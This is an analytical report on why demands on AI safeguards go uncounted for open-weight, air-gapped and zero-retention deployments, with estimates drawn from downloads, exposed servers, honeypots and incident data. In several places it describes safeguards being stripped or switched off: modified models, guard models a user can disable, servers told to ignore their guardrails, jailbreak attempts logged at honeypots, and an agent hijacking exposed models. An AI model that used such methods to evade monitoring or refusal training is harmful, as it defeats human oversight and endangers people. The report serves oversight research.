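Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models altered in this way already exist. Requests to these copies place no demands on refusal training because it has been removed.

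An invented example shows why a count should separate the two cases. In May, 1,000 people each send one dangerous request to a model on their own machine. The original model, used by 600 of them, refuses 95% of these requests, and an altered copy, used by the other 400, refuses none. In June the same people send the same requests, but 300 of the original model's users have switched to the altered copy.

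| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Demands on refusal training | 600 | 300 |
| Dangerous answers from the original model | 30 | 15 |
| Dangerous answers from altered copies | 400 | 700 |
| All dangerous answers | 430 | 715 |

Even a perfect record of demands would show a 50% fall in a month when dangerous answers rose by two-thirds. Better logging could recover the 600 demands missing in May, but it could not raise that number to 1,000. Requests that met no safeguard need to be recorded separately, much as plants record how long a shutdown system was bypassed.

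Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when it adapts the model to its own work. Such a model still has refusal training, so each dangerous request is a demand on that safeguard, but the safeguard fails more often.

Even an unaltered model on a laptop usually has less protection than a hosted chatbot. The developer's account monitoring does not come with the weights, and input and output classifiers run only if the user chooses to run them. A request that would have met four safeguards on the hosted service may meet only one on the laptop. If the developer counts demands by layer, such an unreported request is missing from only one of the four counts, because it placed no demand on the other three layers.

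### Private machines, company servers and commercial hosts

On a private machine, only the user or the software can keep a record, and neither has to. The EU's AI Act will require event logs for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not when someone chats with a model at home.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can log every prompt, add its own classifier and link requests to employees' accounts. Its records could be fuller than those OpenAI has for a customer with zero data retention. But for an ordinary office chatbot, the company decides whether to do any of this, and any logs stay on its servers.

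According to Tse and colleagues, EU rules require developers of the most capable open models, those with "systemic risk", to track and report serious incidents, and a company that changes a model substantially can become its legal provider. But a request that the model refuses is normally not a serious incident, so these reports would cover harm and leave out most demands, as the oil industry's public figures do.

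A commercial host runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access. Every prompt passes through those servers, so the host can check it just as Anthropic checks a prompt to Claude. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, concluded that such hosts may be able to monitor use about as well as application developers can. The model's developer sees nothing unless the host shares its records. If five hosts offer the same model, the developer needs figures from all five, and their classifiers may define "dangerous" differently.

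Some hosts choose protected hardware that prevents them from seeing users' prompts or the models' answers. One is Tinfoil, whose servers run two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, for the chat service of the search company DuckDuckGo. OpenAI and Google monitor their own chatbots, but they cannot see these conversations either. As with other confidential services, counting demands on the safeguards would require a counter inside the hardware.

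Users can move between these arrangements without changing programs. LM Studio and Ollama, another popular program for local models, both offer cloud models alongside the ones on the user's machine. If the user picks a cloud model, the next prompt goes to a server. LM Studio promises that nobody involved keeps the prompt after the request is complete, and Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) contains a similar promise. A survey that asked only which program people used would therefore not show whether a host could have counted their requests.

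The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The most capable models are therefore likely to run on company servers and commercial hosts, where somebody could keep a record, although this helps little if the attackers own the servers.

### Closed models on isolated networks

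A developer can also be unable to see how a closed model is used. Google Cloud sells its Gemini models to run in customers' own data centres, including "air-gapped" ones with no connection to outside networks. The customer has no right to copy or publish the weights, but its prompts stay inside the data centre.

Court filings describe Anthropic's access to Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a dispute over the company's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic went to court and had to answer the suggestion that it could sabotage its model during a war. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a declaration by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, who wrote that the company's staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable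 the model, and cannot see what military users type. He added that Anthropic can update the model only if the government and its cloud provider approve.

Anthropic repeated the point to a federal appeals court in April, saying that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in downplaying its control, but a false statement in court could have serious consequences, and The Next Web describes the same limits for Google, which cannot see queries or outputs on air-gapped classified networks.

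Only the Department of Defense and its cloud provider could have recorded how often Claude refused a request. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work. If the department kept a log of refusals, the log presumably stays there.

Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified settings for any lawful purpose. In a letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, employees who opposed such work had warned that harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.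 If Google switched off a filter, fewer requests would be blocked even if users kept asking for the same things.

Google Cloud's standard terms for air-gapped customers, the *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, list access logs among the measures customers must take to stop unauthorised people from copying or changing the models. These logs would not show a refusal. The terms also make customers solely responsible for the output if they disable or modify the safety filters. The Pentagon's contract may differ from these terms.

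Customers could get somewhat closer to a demand count from audit logs, which typically record which account used a service and when. Google Cloud's *Audited components* lists pre-trained AI services among the parts of an air-gapped installation that have audit logs. Those logs could give the customer its total use, which is the denominator of a demand rate, but to get the numerator it would have to run a classifier over the prompts or answers. Google might be able to help in person, because its terms offer the main Gemini models only on installations that Google operates.

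OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says that it serves the Pentagon only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers there, and has staff with security clearances involved. If so, OpenAI can count demands on a classified network, although secrecy rules might prevent it from publishing the total.

The Pentagon apparently wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained by Biddle, that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Such a clause would reduce the number of refusals even if people's requests stayed the same.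 It might be partly justified, since a question about explosives that is alarming from a stranger can be routine from an army engineer. A military count would need its own definition of a dangerous request and should not be combined with a civilian count.

### How an open-weight developer describes the loss

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases the weights of its GLM models, published a joint framework in November 2026. In it, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that once the weights are public, a developer cannot monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse, trace misuse to its source or know when someone has got around a safeguard. Casper and colleagues, who are mostly academics and safety researchers, reach the same conclusion. The admission is more persuasive coming from Z.AI, which has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

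Tse and colleagues weigh several benefits against this loss. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can keep it on their premises, and people without a reliable connection can use a model offline. Security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own systems when responding to an attack. Outside researchers can look for flaws and check the developer's claims, and some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights. Tse and colleagues also point out that closed developers see only part of how people use their models downstream.

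The missing record is hard to separate from privacy and offline use, since both depend on prompts staying local. Outside testing partly makes up for it, because anyone with the weights can measure how often an open model, or an altered version of it, fails to refuse dangerous requests. This is harder with a closed model. But testing cannot show how many dangerous requests people actually make.

A developer can learn something about those requests before it releases a model's weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then more widely through its own interface, and finally as weights. While a model is available only through the developer's interface, the developer can count demands on it. Those counts provide a baseline, but users may behave differently once they can run the model in private.

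### Could the software report back?

A runtime, the program that loads and runs a model, could in principle send its maker a count of safety events. Four widely used ones publish what they collect:

| Runtime | What it may send | What that could show |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | App version and operating system at update checks; anonymised model searches | Which models are popular |
| Ollama | App version, number of requests, model downloads | Roughly how much people use it |
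| vLLM | Hardware, model architecture, settings | What type of model runs on which chips |
| Text Generation Inference | Start, stop and a signal every 15 minutes | How long a server has been running |

None of the four lists refusals or classifier flags among these data. Ollama might count a request for malware that the model refuses, but it would count it the same way as any other request. The example record in vLLM's *Usage stats* gives the model's architecture, which an altered copy normally shares with the original, so the record can't be used to tell whether the refusals are intact. Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes the regular signal from Text Generation Inference, its program for running models on servers. A server that runs for 30 days sends about 2,880 of these signals, regardless of how many requests the model refuses.

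A runtime would need a classifier to report refusals or dangerous requests. A developer could bundle the model with a guard model, a smaller model that checks prompts and answers. The runtime could count the guard model's flags by category and send the totals through secure aggregation once a week. The guard model would also flag dangerous requests to a copy of the model that doesn't refuse them.

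The runtime could report a fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them, to distinguish such copies from the original. But many people use compressed copies so that a model fits on their machine, and compression also changes the fingerprint. The developer would have to publish a list of fingerprints for harmless versions, or it would mistake these users for people who had removed the safeguards.

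The bigger problem is that users control the machine. vLLM lets them turn off its statistics with a single setting, and Text Generation Inference collects them only when it runs in a Docker container, a common way to package software. Even without such options, a user could disconnect from the internet or open the same weights in another program. Tse et al. and Casper et al. agree that anyone with the weights can trivially disable a guard model. Tse et al. still recommend guard models because they prevent accidents and put off unsophisticated attackers. A count from people who left the guard model on would mostly reflect accidents and unsophisticated attacks.

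Developers might one day make reporting compulsory. Tse and colleagues mention early research on encrypting a model's weights so that the model runs only after authorised decryption. A developer could release the key only to software that reports its counts. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models, and if the key required regular check-ins, people without a connection could no longer use the model.

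Built-in reporting is more likely to work on a company's servers, because the person typing the prompt usually can't change the software. An employee who wants help stealing passwords can't switch off the employer's guard model, and the employer has its own reasons to leave it on. The runtime could keep the counter on the company's servers by default, in a standard format, so that the company can provide a figure if a regulator or the model's developer asks for one.

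## Estimating disconnected use from outside

Open-weight models often run on systems that don't report how they are used, so researchers estimate their use from indirect evidence, mainly downloads, servers left open to the internet, and harm discovered afterwards. This evidence shows that thousands of models with weakened safeguards are in circulation and that criminals use some of them. It doesn't show how many dangerous requests people make, or how many of those a safeguard stops. Decoy servers come closest to measuring this because they record real requests, but those requests come from strangers looking for open machines rather than from people using their own.

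### Model downloads

Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open-weight models, publishes a download count for each repository, the folder that holds a model's files. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used the site to measure how far models with weakened safeguards had spread. A script searched names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms that tend to mark such models, then removed duplicates and most software that doesn't generate text. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts.

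These repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, excluding 837 with no download figure. That total is a small share of all downloads, since one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Sokhansanj also sent unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 74.1% of the prompts on average, compared with 18.8% for the unmodified ones. Compliance among the modified models ranged from 35% to 96%, so many still have some refusal training left.

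A download is not a user. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone who runs a model on a new rented machine every day may download it every day. In the other direction, a commercial host can download a model once and serve it to 100,000 customers. To get from downloads to demands, a researcher would need three more numbers:

demands = downloads × active users per download × requests per user × share of requests that are dangerous

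OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. If there are 0.1 to 1 active users per download, each user sends 10 to 1,000 requests a month, and one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 requests is dangerous, there could be 30 to 3 million demands a month.

Developers also miss downloads if they look only at their own repositories. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models fine-tuned from another model, and 4% to compressed copies.

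### Newer counts of modified models

The number of modified models found depends on the search. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper reported about 7,000 from two search terms. The newest large count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the security company 10a Labs (2026), found 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 hold original modified models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, and the rest are merged models and datasets.

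10a Labs started with 17,727 search results and had a language model check each one, which removed about 30% as false hits. Sokhansanj filtered the results by type of model but didn't check them individually in this way, and the search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models with intact safeguards. Sokhansanj's list of 8,608 therefore probably contains a fair number of false hits. Both searches would miss a modified model with an ordinary name and description.

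People published about 89 original modified models a month until late 2025, when a new tool made them much easier to produce, and about 338 a month afterwards. But use doesn't seem to follow supply closely. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend these models, 411 of them explicitly malicious. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. This rise began months before the surge in new models and coincided with improvements in Ollama that made the models easier to install. An estimate of use based on the number of models would therefore have dated the increase too late.

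### Traffic at commercial hosts

Commercial hosts usually charge by the token, so they have to measure how much text each model processes. A routing service, which passes each request to one of several hosts, can add up this traffic across them. Traffic is a better proxy than downloads in one respect, because it measures use and so excludes models that people download but never run.

Token counts are a poor measure of danger. Summarising a long book might take 150,000 tokens, while a question about making a weapon might take 50. If a publisher starts sending the host 1,000 books a month, monthly traffic rises by 150 million tokens, but the number of dangerous requests may not change.

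Refusal counts at a host can also be misleading. Venice.ai offers 144 models and markets some as uncensored. According to 10a Labs, Venice reports that one of these refuses only 2.2% of the time. Counting that model's refusals would miss nearly all the dangerous requests it receives, although Venice could find them with a classifier.

Hosted traffic is also a biased guide to what happens on private machines. Laptops can't run the largest models, so a ranking by hosted traffic will overstate those models' share of private use. People with something to hide have a reason to avoid hosts. If a host starts banning accounts for misuse and the banned users move to their own machines, the host will record less misuse while private misuse increases.

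### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama normally answers only programs on the same machine. An owner can open it to the internet with one setting, and it then answers anyone, without a password. Search engines such as FOFA and Shodan, which index devices connected to the internet, make these servers easy to find. A typical survey works as follows:

1. The researcher searches for signs of a particular program, such as its usual port (a numbered channel for network traffic) or the words "Ollama is running".
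2. The researcher checks some of the results to remove false matches.
3. A script asks each server, or a sample of them, which models it has installed.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 15 programs and found 320,102 services in April 2025. The total includes 24,531 instances of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may have no language model behind it. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had found nearly 268,000 exposed systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 nine months earlier. Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a program for automating office tasks that may also have no language model behind it.

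Even counts of Ollama alone vary greatly. They appear in Hou and colleagues' survey, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by a researcher writing as insecurestack. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports another count, by the security company Rapid7.

| Survey | When | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
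| Censys | Undated | 10,600 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | About 25,000 |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

These numbers were counted in different ways, so they are not evidence that use rose and then collapsed. SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared during the 293 days, and it saw 36% of them only once. Home internet addresses often change, so it may have counted one machine as several. A core of about 23,000 servers produced most of the activity, a number much closer to insecurestack's figure. Censys counted only high-confidence matches. It also found that more than a quarter of its servers were not on Ollama's usual port, so a search limited to that port would miss them.

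Repeating a search doesn't guarantee a reliable trend. insecurestack cites a September 2025 count by Cisco Talos, which used the same search engine and method and found 1,139 servers. The number may have grown to 25,000 in seven months, but a change in what the search engine returned seems at least as likely to explain much of the increase.

A survey can reveal a little about safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its guardrails. There were probably more, because it could read only the instructions that servers disclosed. A server's list of installed models is less dependable. Rapid7 found signs of interference by strangers on 54.8% of the servers, including models that the owner may not have installed. It also found 1,190 servers listing names such as "gpt-4o", a closed OpenAI model. The models listed under these names were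 presumably small open ones.

These surveys don't count demands, because the researchers did not see what people asked the models. Rapid7, for example, sent no prompts and read only the model lists. More importantly, the surveys miss any laptop running Ollama with its default settings. They cover people who opened their servers, often by mistake, and those people may use AI quite differently from someone who is careful to hide.

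### Decoy servers

Researchers can see actual requests by setting up decoys that look like badly protected AI servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys run by the fraud-prevention company Vectoral. The decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks from late October 2026.

Very few of those requests would count as demands on an AI safeguard. About three quarters only checked what was on the server. Another 5.8%, or about 25,000, tested or used the model without permission, and one client sent the same piece of arithmetic 6,408 times. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards or extract its hidden instructions made up 1.8%, or about 7,700 requests, and came from only 32 addresses, an average of 240 each. As with the attacker who sends 400 variants of a prompt, the number of requests is a poor measure of the number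 of people.

Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* recorded three operators who used its decoys to run offensive security tools. One had given an AI agent a persona designed to suppress refusals. Decoys are good at revealing this kind of misuse, including attempts that lead to no harm. But they measure people who steal computing power, and most people who run a private model have their own. Multiplying the decoys' figures by the number of open servers would therefore estimate demands from intruders and omit the owners' own requests.

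### Indirect signs for the developer

Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer of an open-weight model can learn about misuse it can't observe by looking at abuse of comparable closed models, monitoring modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with other companies. They acknowledge that the developer still won't see the misuse directly, but expect these methods to reveal types of misuse.

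Abuse of closed models is better evidence of what kinds of abuse happen on open models than of how often they happen. If several closed providers notice a new kind of fraud, the same fraud is probably happening on open models too. But the rate may differ. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a closed model is dangerous, and analysts guess that people send 50 million requests a month to a similar open model on private machines. Applying the closed model's rate gives 5,000 dangerous requests a month. If the guess is right but private users are five times as likely to make such requests, because some of them left the closed service after it refused them, the real number is 25,000.

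By watching public copies, a developer can learn which versions of its model exist and how well each refuses. However, a drop in the number of public copies doesn't necessarily mean that fewer are in use. An account that had posted 936 of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A new count would be lower by up to 936, but anyone who had already downloaded those files could still use them.

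Several shared warnings may describe the same campaign. The number of warnings may also rise only because more companies have started sharing them, just as near-miss reports increase when a chemical plant first starts collecting them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, requires developers of open models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, evaluate their models, test them against attacks and protect them from hackers. None of these duties would give a developer a count of refused requests.

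### Watermarks and model fingerprints

When harmful material turns up, investigators may want to know which model produced it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model leaves in its text or images. A model fingerprint is a pattern in the model itself, such as a distinctive response to a secret question, that identifies later copies. This kind of fingerprint is supposed to survive changes to the model, unlike the exact fingerprint of the weights that a runtime could report.

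If watermarks worked, an email provider could count phishing messages that came from a particular open model, even if criminals had run it offline. Casper and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Some watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, and people who run their own copy of the model can switch that software off. Developers can build a mark into the weights instead, but common changes such as compression and further training can make the mark undetectable.

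This weakness would also bias any count. Copies without safeguards answer more dangerous requests, and they are more likely to have lost the mark than unmodified copies, which still have their original refusal training. A count of watermarked phishing emails could then make the unmodified model look like the main source of the problem.

Other researchers try to work out a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models. This can work without a planted mark, but it is expensive on a large scale. Comparing each of 10a Labs' 12,360 repositories with every other one would take

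12,360 × 12,359 ÷ 2 ≈ 76 million comparisons

Checking each model only against a list of well-known originals would take far fewer comparisons. Current methods work poorly when a model combines several parents or when someone deliberately hides its origin.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of these techniques in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and several image and video generators, though a developer may use a technique without reporting it. Even a perfect watermark would not help outsiders detect a refusal, because the user has no harmful output to pass on.

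### Harm found afterwards

Some misuse of private models comes to light when it hurts someone, and the clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material with AI. Casper's talk cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that runs a reporting hotline, as saying that offenders prefer these models because they work offline, where hardly anyone can moderate or detect what they do.

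Hotline reports are valuable because they reveal harm that no developer could have logged. But they count only what people find online. One offender may generate thousands of images in an evening, and another may never share any. The number of reports also depends on how actively the hotline searches and how many people know about it.

Cyberattacks leave traces too. Sysdig, a security company, described an attacker who found someone else's open Ollama server, checked that it would answer, and pointed an attack tool at it. Sysdig notes that such a server has no bill or usage limit, and that nothing ties its use to a person. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Malware could also call a model on the infected computer. An analyst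 with a copy of the malware might be able to read the prompts in its code, but would not know how many computers had run it or how often the model had refused.

All these cases show misuse that at least partly succeeded. Suppose people send 1,000 dangerous requests to a private model. It refuses 950, and five of the 50 answers lead to crimes. If the developer then releases a version that refuses 990, and the same proportion of answers leads to crimes, there will be one crime. Police would see an 80% fall in these crimes even though the number of requests stayed at 1,000.

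The one exception is a seized computer. LM Studio and similar programs save conversations on the user's machine, so police may find refused requests along with answered ones. These records could show how often one offender tried before succeeding, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how ordinary users behave, because police seize computers from people they already suspect.

### Estimating what two lists missed

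Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a group that nobody can count completely. Biologists studying wild fish, for example, mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same arithmetic works with two lists of criminal operations.

Suppose the police know of 60 operations that use private AI models for fraud, a security company knows of 40, and eight are on both lists. The police list contains eight of the company's 40, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all operations, the total is 60 ÷ 0.2, which is the same as

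60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300

The two lists together name 92 different operations, so about 208 would be unknown to both.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the overlap. With ten matches it would be 240, and with six it would be 400. Matching is also hard, because the police may know an operation by a suspect's name, while the company may know it by the software the operation uses. If investigators recognised only four of the eight matches, the estimate would double to 600.

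The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose the police share their files with the company, and this raises the overlap to 24. The estimate falls to 60 × 40 ÷ 24, or 100, although there are still 300 operations. If the police and the company specialise in different countries and only two cases appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 1,200. A third list can help detect such links, as long as it isn't tied to the other two in the same way.

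More lists cannot reveal operations that have no chance of appearing on any of them. If another 500 operations worked entirely offline, sold nothing and left no victim who suspected AI, both lists and their overlap would stay the same, and the estimate would remain 300 when the true total was 800. This is a serious problem for disconnected models, because the estimate is supposed to include the operations that are hardest to detect.

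It is unclear whether anyone has applied capture-recapture to AI misuse. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs each compiled a list of modified models. Neither used capture-recapture, but someone could apply it to the period both lists cover. The estimate would probably be too low because both searched the same website with similar terms, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. It would also measure only the number of modified models on Hugging Face, and a single model may have one user or a million.

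## How missing records distort an industry-wide count

Nobody appears to publish an industry-wide count of demands on AI safeguards, or to have proposed one. If somebody added up companies' figures, the total could fall because people had moved to services that keep no records, or rise because a company had started keeping them. The true number of demands would also be very uncertain. In an invented example below, 200,000 recorded demands are compatible with a true total from 206,000 to 1.66 million. Following the same group of services over time would give a more reliable trend, but only for the people who keep using those services.

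### What the industry counts today

Most existing figures count incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents of AI harm in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It describes these figures as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of serious cases. Even a complete list of incidents would leave out most demands on safeguards, because it would include only cases where something went wrong.

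Some proposals also cover near misses. In August 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents and near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an incident within four business days, describe their repairs within 90 days, and also report "certain near misses". SAFE would look for recurring failures in the reports, which requires detailed cases more than totals. A company that blocked 50,000 requests might therefore fully serve that purpose by writing up the five most instructive.

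*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons on near-miss reporting from nine safety-critical industries, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends easy reporting channels inside each organisation. Such reporting would help people learn from individual cases but would not produce an industry-wide rate of demands on AI safeguards.

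Calculating a demand rate also requires a measure of use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest that governments ask the companies hosting AI models for their total volume of use, broken down by sector and region. They warn that if reporting is voluntary, the companies that provide the most information may not be typical. They also expect difficulty collecting this data for open-weight models on private hardware, because the hosts are small and scattered.

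The closest thing to an industry-wide index comes from insurance research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides an index of AI incidents by an index of AI use, as an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The incident index combines press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and the moderation figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew about 3.8-fold and the use index about 19-fold, so the ratio fell by about 80%.

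Trout and colleagues tested this result by leaving out one or two data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The test shows that no single series is responsible for the fall, but it can't rule out an error that affects most of the series together, such as a growing share of failures that nobody reports. If incidents per unit of use had really stayed level, the share of incidents that reached the index would have had to drop to about a fifth of its 2023 value. That is a large drop, though Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting of press incidents is growing.

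Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that the index mixes very different things, including harm that happened and misuse that a company stopped. The count depends heavily on what they include. In 2024, OpenAI removed a large number of shared chat links after changing its policy on them. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year, so the researchers excluded them.

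### Anthropic's banned accounts

Company figures have similar problems. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. Earlier figures are in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*. Anthropic added the newest figures in July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
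|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The 1.45 million figure counts banned accounts, not requests, so it can't be used as a count of demands. One banned account may have sent 400 dangerous requests, or it may be one of 400 that the same person opened. If a classifier blocks a user's only dangerous request, the user may keep the account, and the figure would then omit that demand.

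Some bans may involve no dangerous request. In 2025 the stated reason for a ban was a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. The January 2026 edition adds violations of the commercial and consumer terms and of the policy on supported regions. Anthropic can therefore ban someone for using Claude from a country it does not serve, even if that person only asked for recipes. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason or give a figure for use, so outsiders cannot calculate a ban rate.

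The number of bans then rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic does not explain why. The wider list of grounds can't fully explain the rise, since it already applied to the 1.45 million. Anthropic may have had many more users, found a network of fake accounts, or improved its detection. Anthropic also overturned about 11% of appealed bans in that period, up from about 3% in the previous one, which suggests its new bans included more mistakes. But most banned users did not appeal, so the 11% is not the error rate for all bans.

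### A count that many companies already share

Companies do report one kind of harm to a common body. US law requires them to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million reports from 2025 that had some connection to generative AI.

That figure shows what can go wrong when companies pool numbers without a common definition. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, and investigators could act on none of them. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and journalists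 and politicians took this as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. But 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned its planned training data and found matches to known images of real victims. None of those reports involved AI-generated material.

Amazon later said it had set its scanner to be over-inclusive, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the files were apparently not abuse material.

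In NCMEC's breakdown for 2025, more than 30,000 reports, about 2% of the headline number, concerned users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading images and writing prompts. This figure is much closer to a count of demands, but it probably misses many attempts too, because the law does not require companies to look for this material, as Souras pointed out when testifying to Congress about NCMEC's work.

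### Coverage as a formula

To see how missing records affect a total, it helps to divide AI use into deployment types, such as logged services, zero data retention (ZDR) traffic and disconnected models. Each type has an amount of use, a demand rate and a coverage, which is the share of its demands that reaches the count. Adding up over all types gives

true total = Σ (use × demand rate)

recorded total = Σ (use × demand rate × coverage)

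Overall coverage is the recorded total divided by the true total. Types with many demands affect it most, even if they account for little use. Suppose logged services handle 90% of requests and record every demand, while the other 10% of requests leave no record but are nine times as likely to be dangerous. Both groups then produce the same number of demands, so overall coverage is 50%.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which add to the recorded total. Amazon's reports show why it is unsafe to treat that total as a minimum, even though some demands go unrecorded. In an invented case, a service receives 200,000 real demands among 1,000 million requests. Its classifier catches 80% of the demands, or 160,000, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless requests, or about 100,000. The service records about 260,000 demands, 60,000 more than it received. The count becomes a minimum only after the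 service has removed the false alarms.

### How wide the bounds are

The following example is also invented. It assumes that logged services record every demand on their safeguards and have removed all false alarms, so only the other two rows have gaps.

| Deployment type | Requests (millions) | Demands per million | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged services | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Unreported ZDR traffic | 300 | 20 to 200 | 6,000 to 60,000 |
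| Disconnected use | 200 to 700 | 0 to 2,000 | 0 to 1,400,000 |
| Total | 1,500 to 2,000 | | 206,000 to 1,660,000 |

The 200,000 recorded demands could be anywhere from 12% to 97% of the total. Proxies such as downloads would not narrow this range much, because the rate of demands in disconnected use could be as low as zero. Requests to models without safeguards do not count as demands.

In this example, disconnected use accounts for about 96% of the width of the range. If all ZDR providers reported their demands and the count was exactly 30,000, the total would still lie between 230,000 and 1,630,000. A study that put the disconnected rate between 100 and 500 per million would narrow the total far more, to between 226,000 and 610,000. ZDR reporting is probably easier to arrange, though, since a provider already handles the traffic.

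### What researchers do about unrecorded crime

Criminologists have a similar problem, because many victims never go to the police. Some criminologists use partial identification, which gives the range of answers consistent with the data under assumptions most experts would accept. Adding stronger assumptions narrows the range, and readers can see how much of the precision comes from those assumptions.

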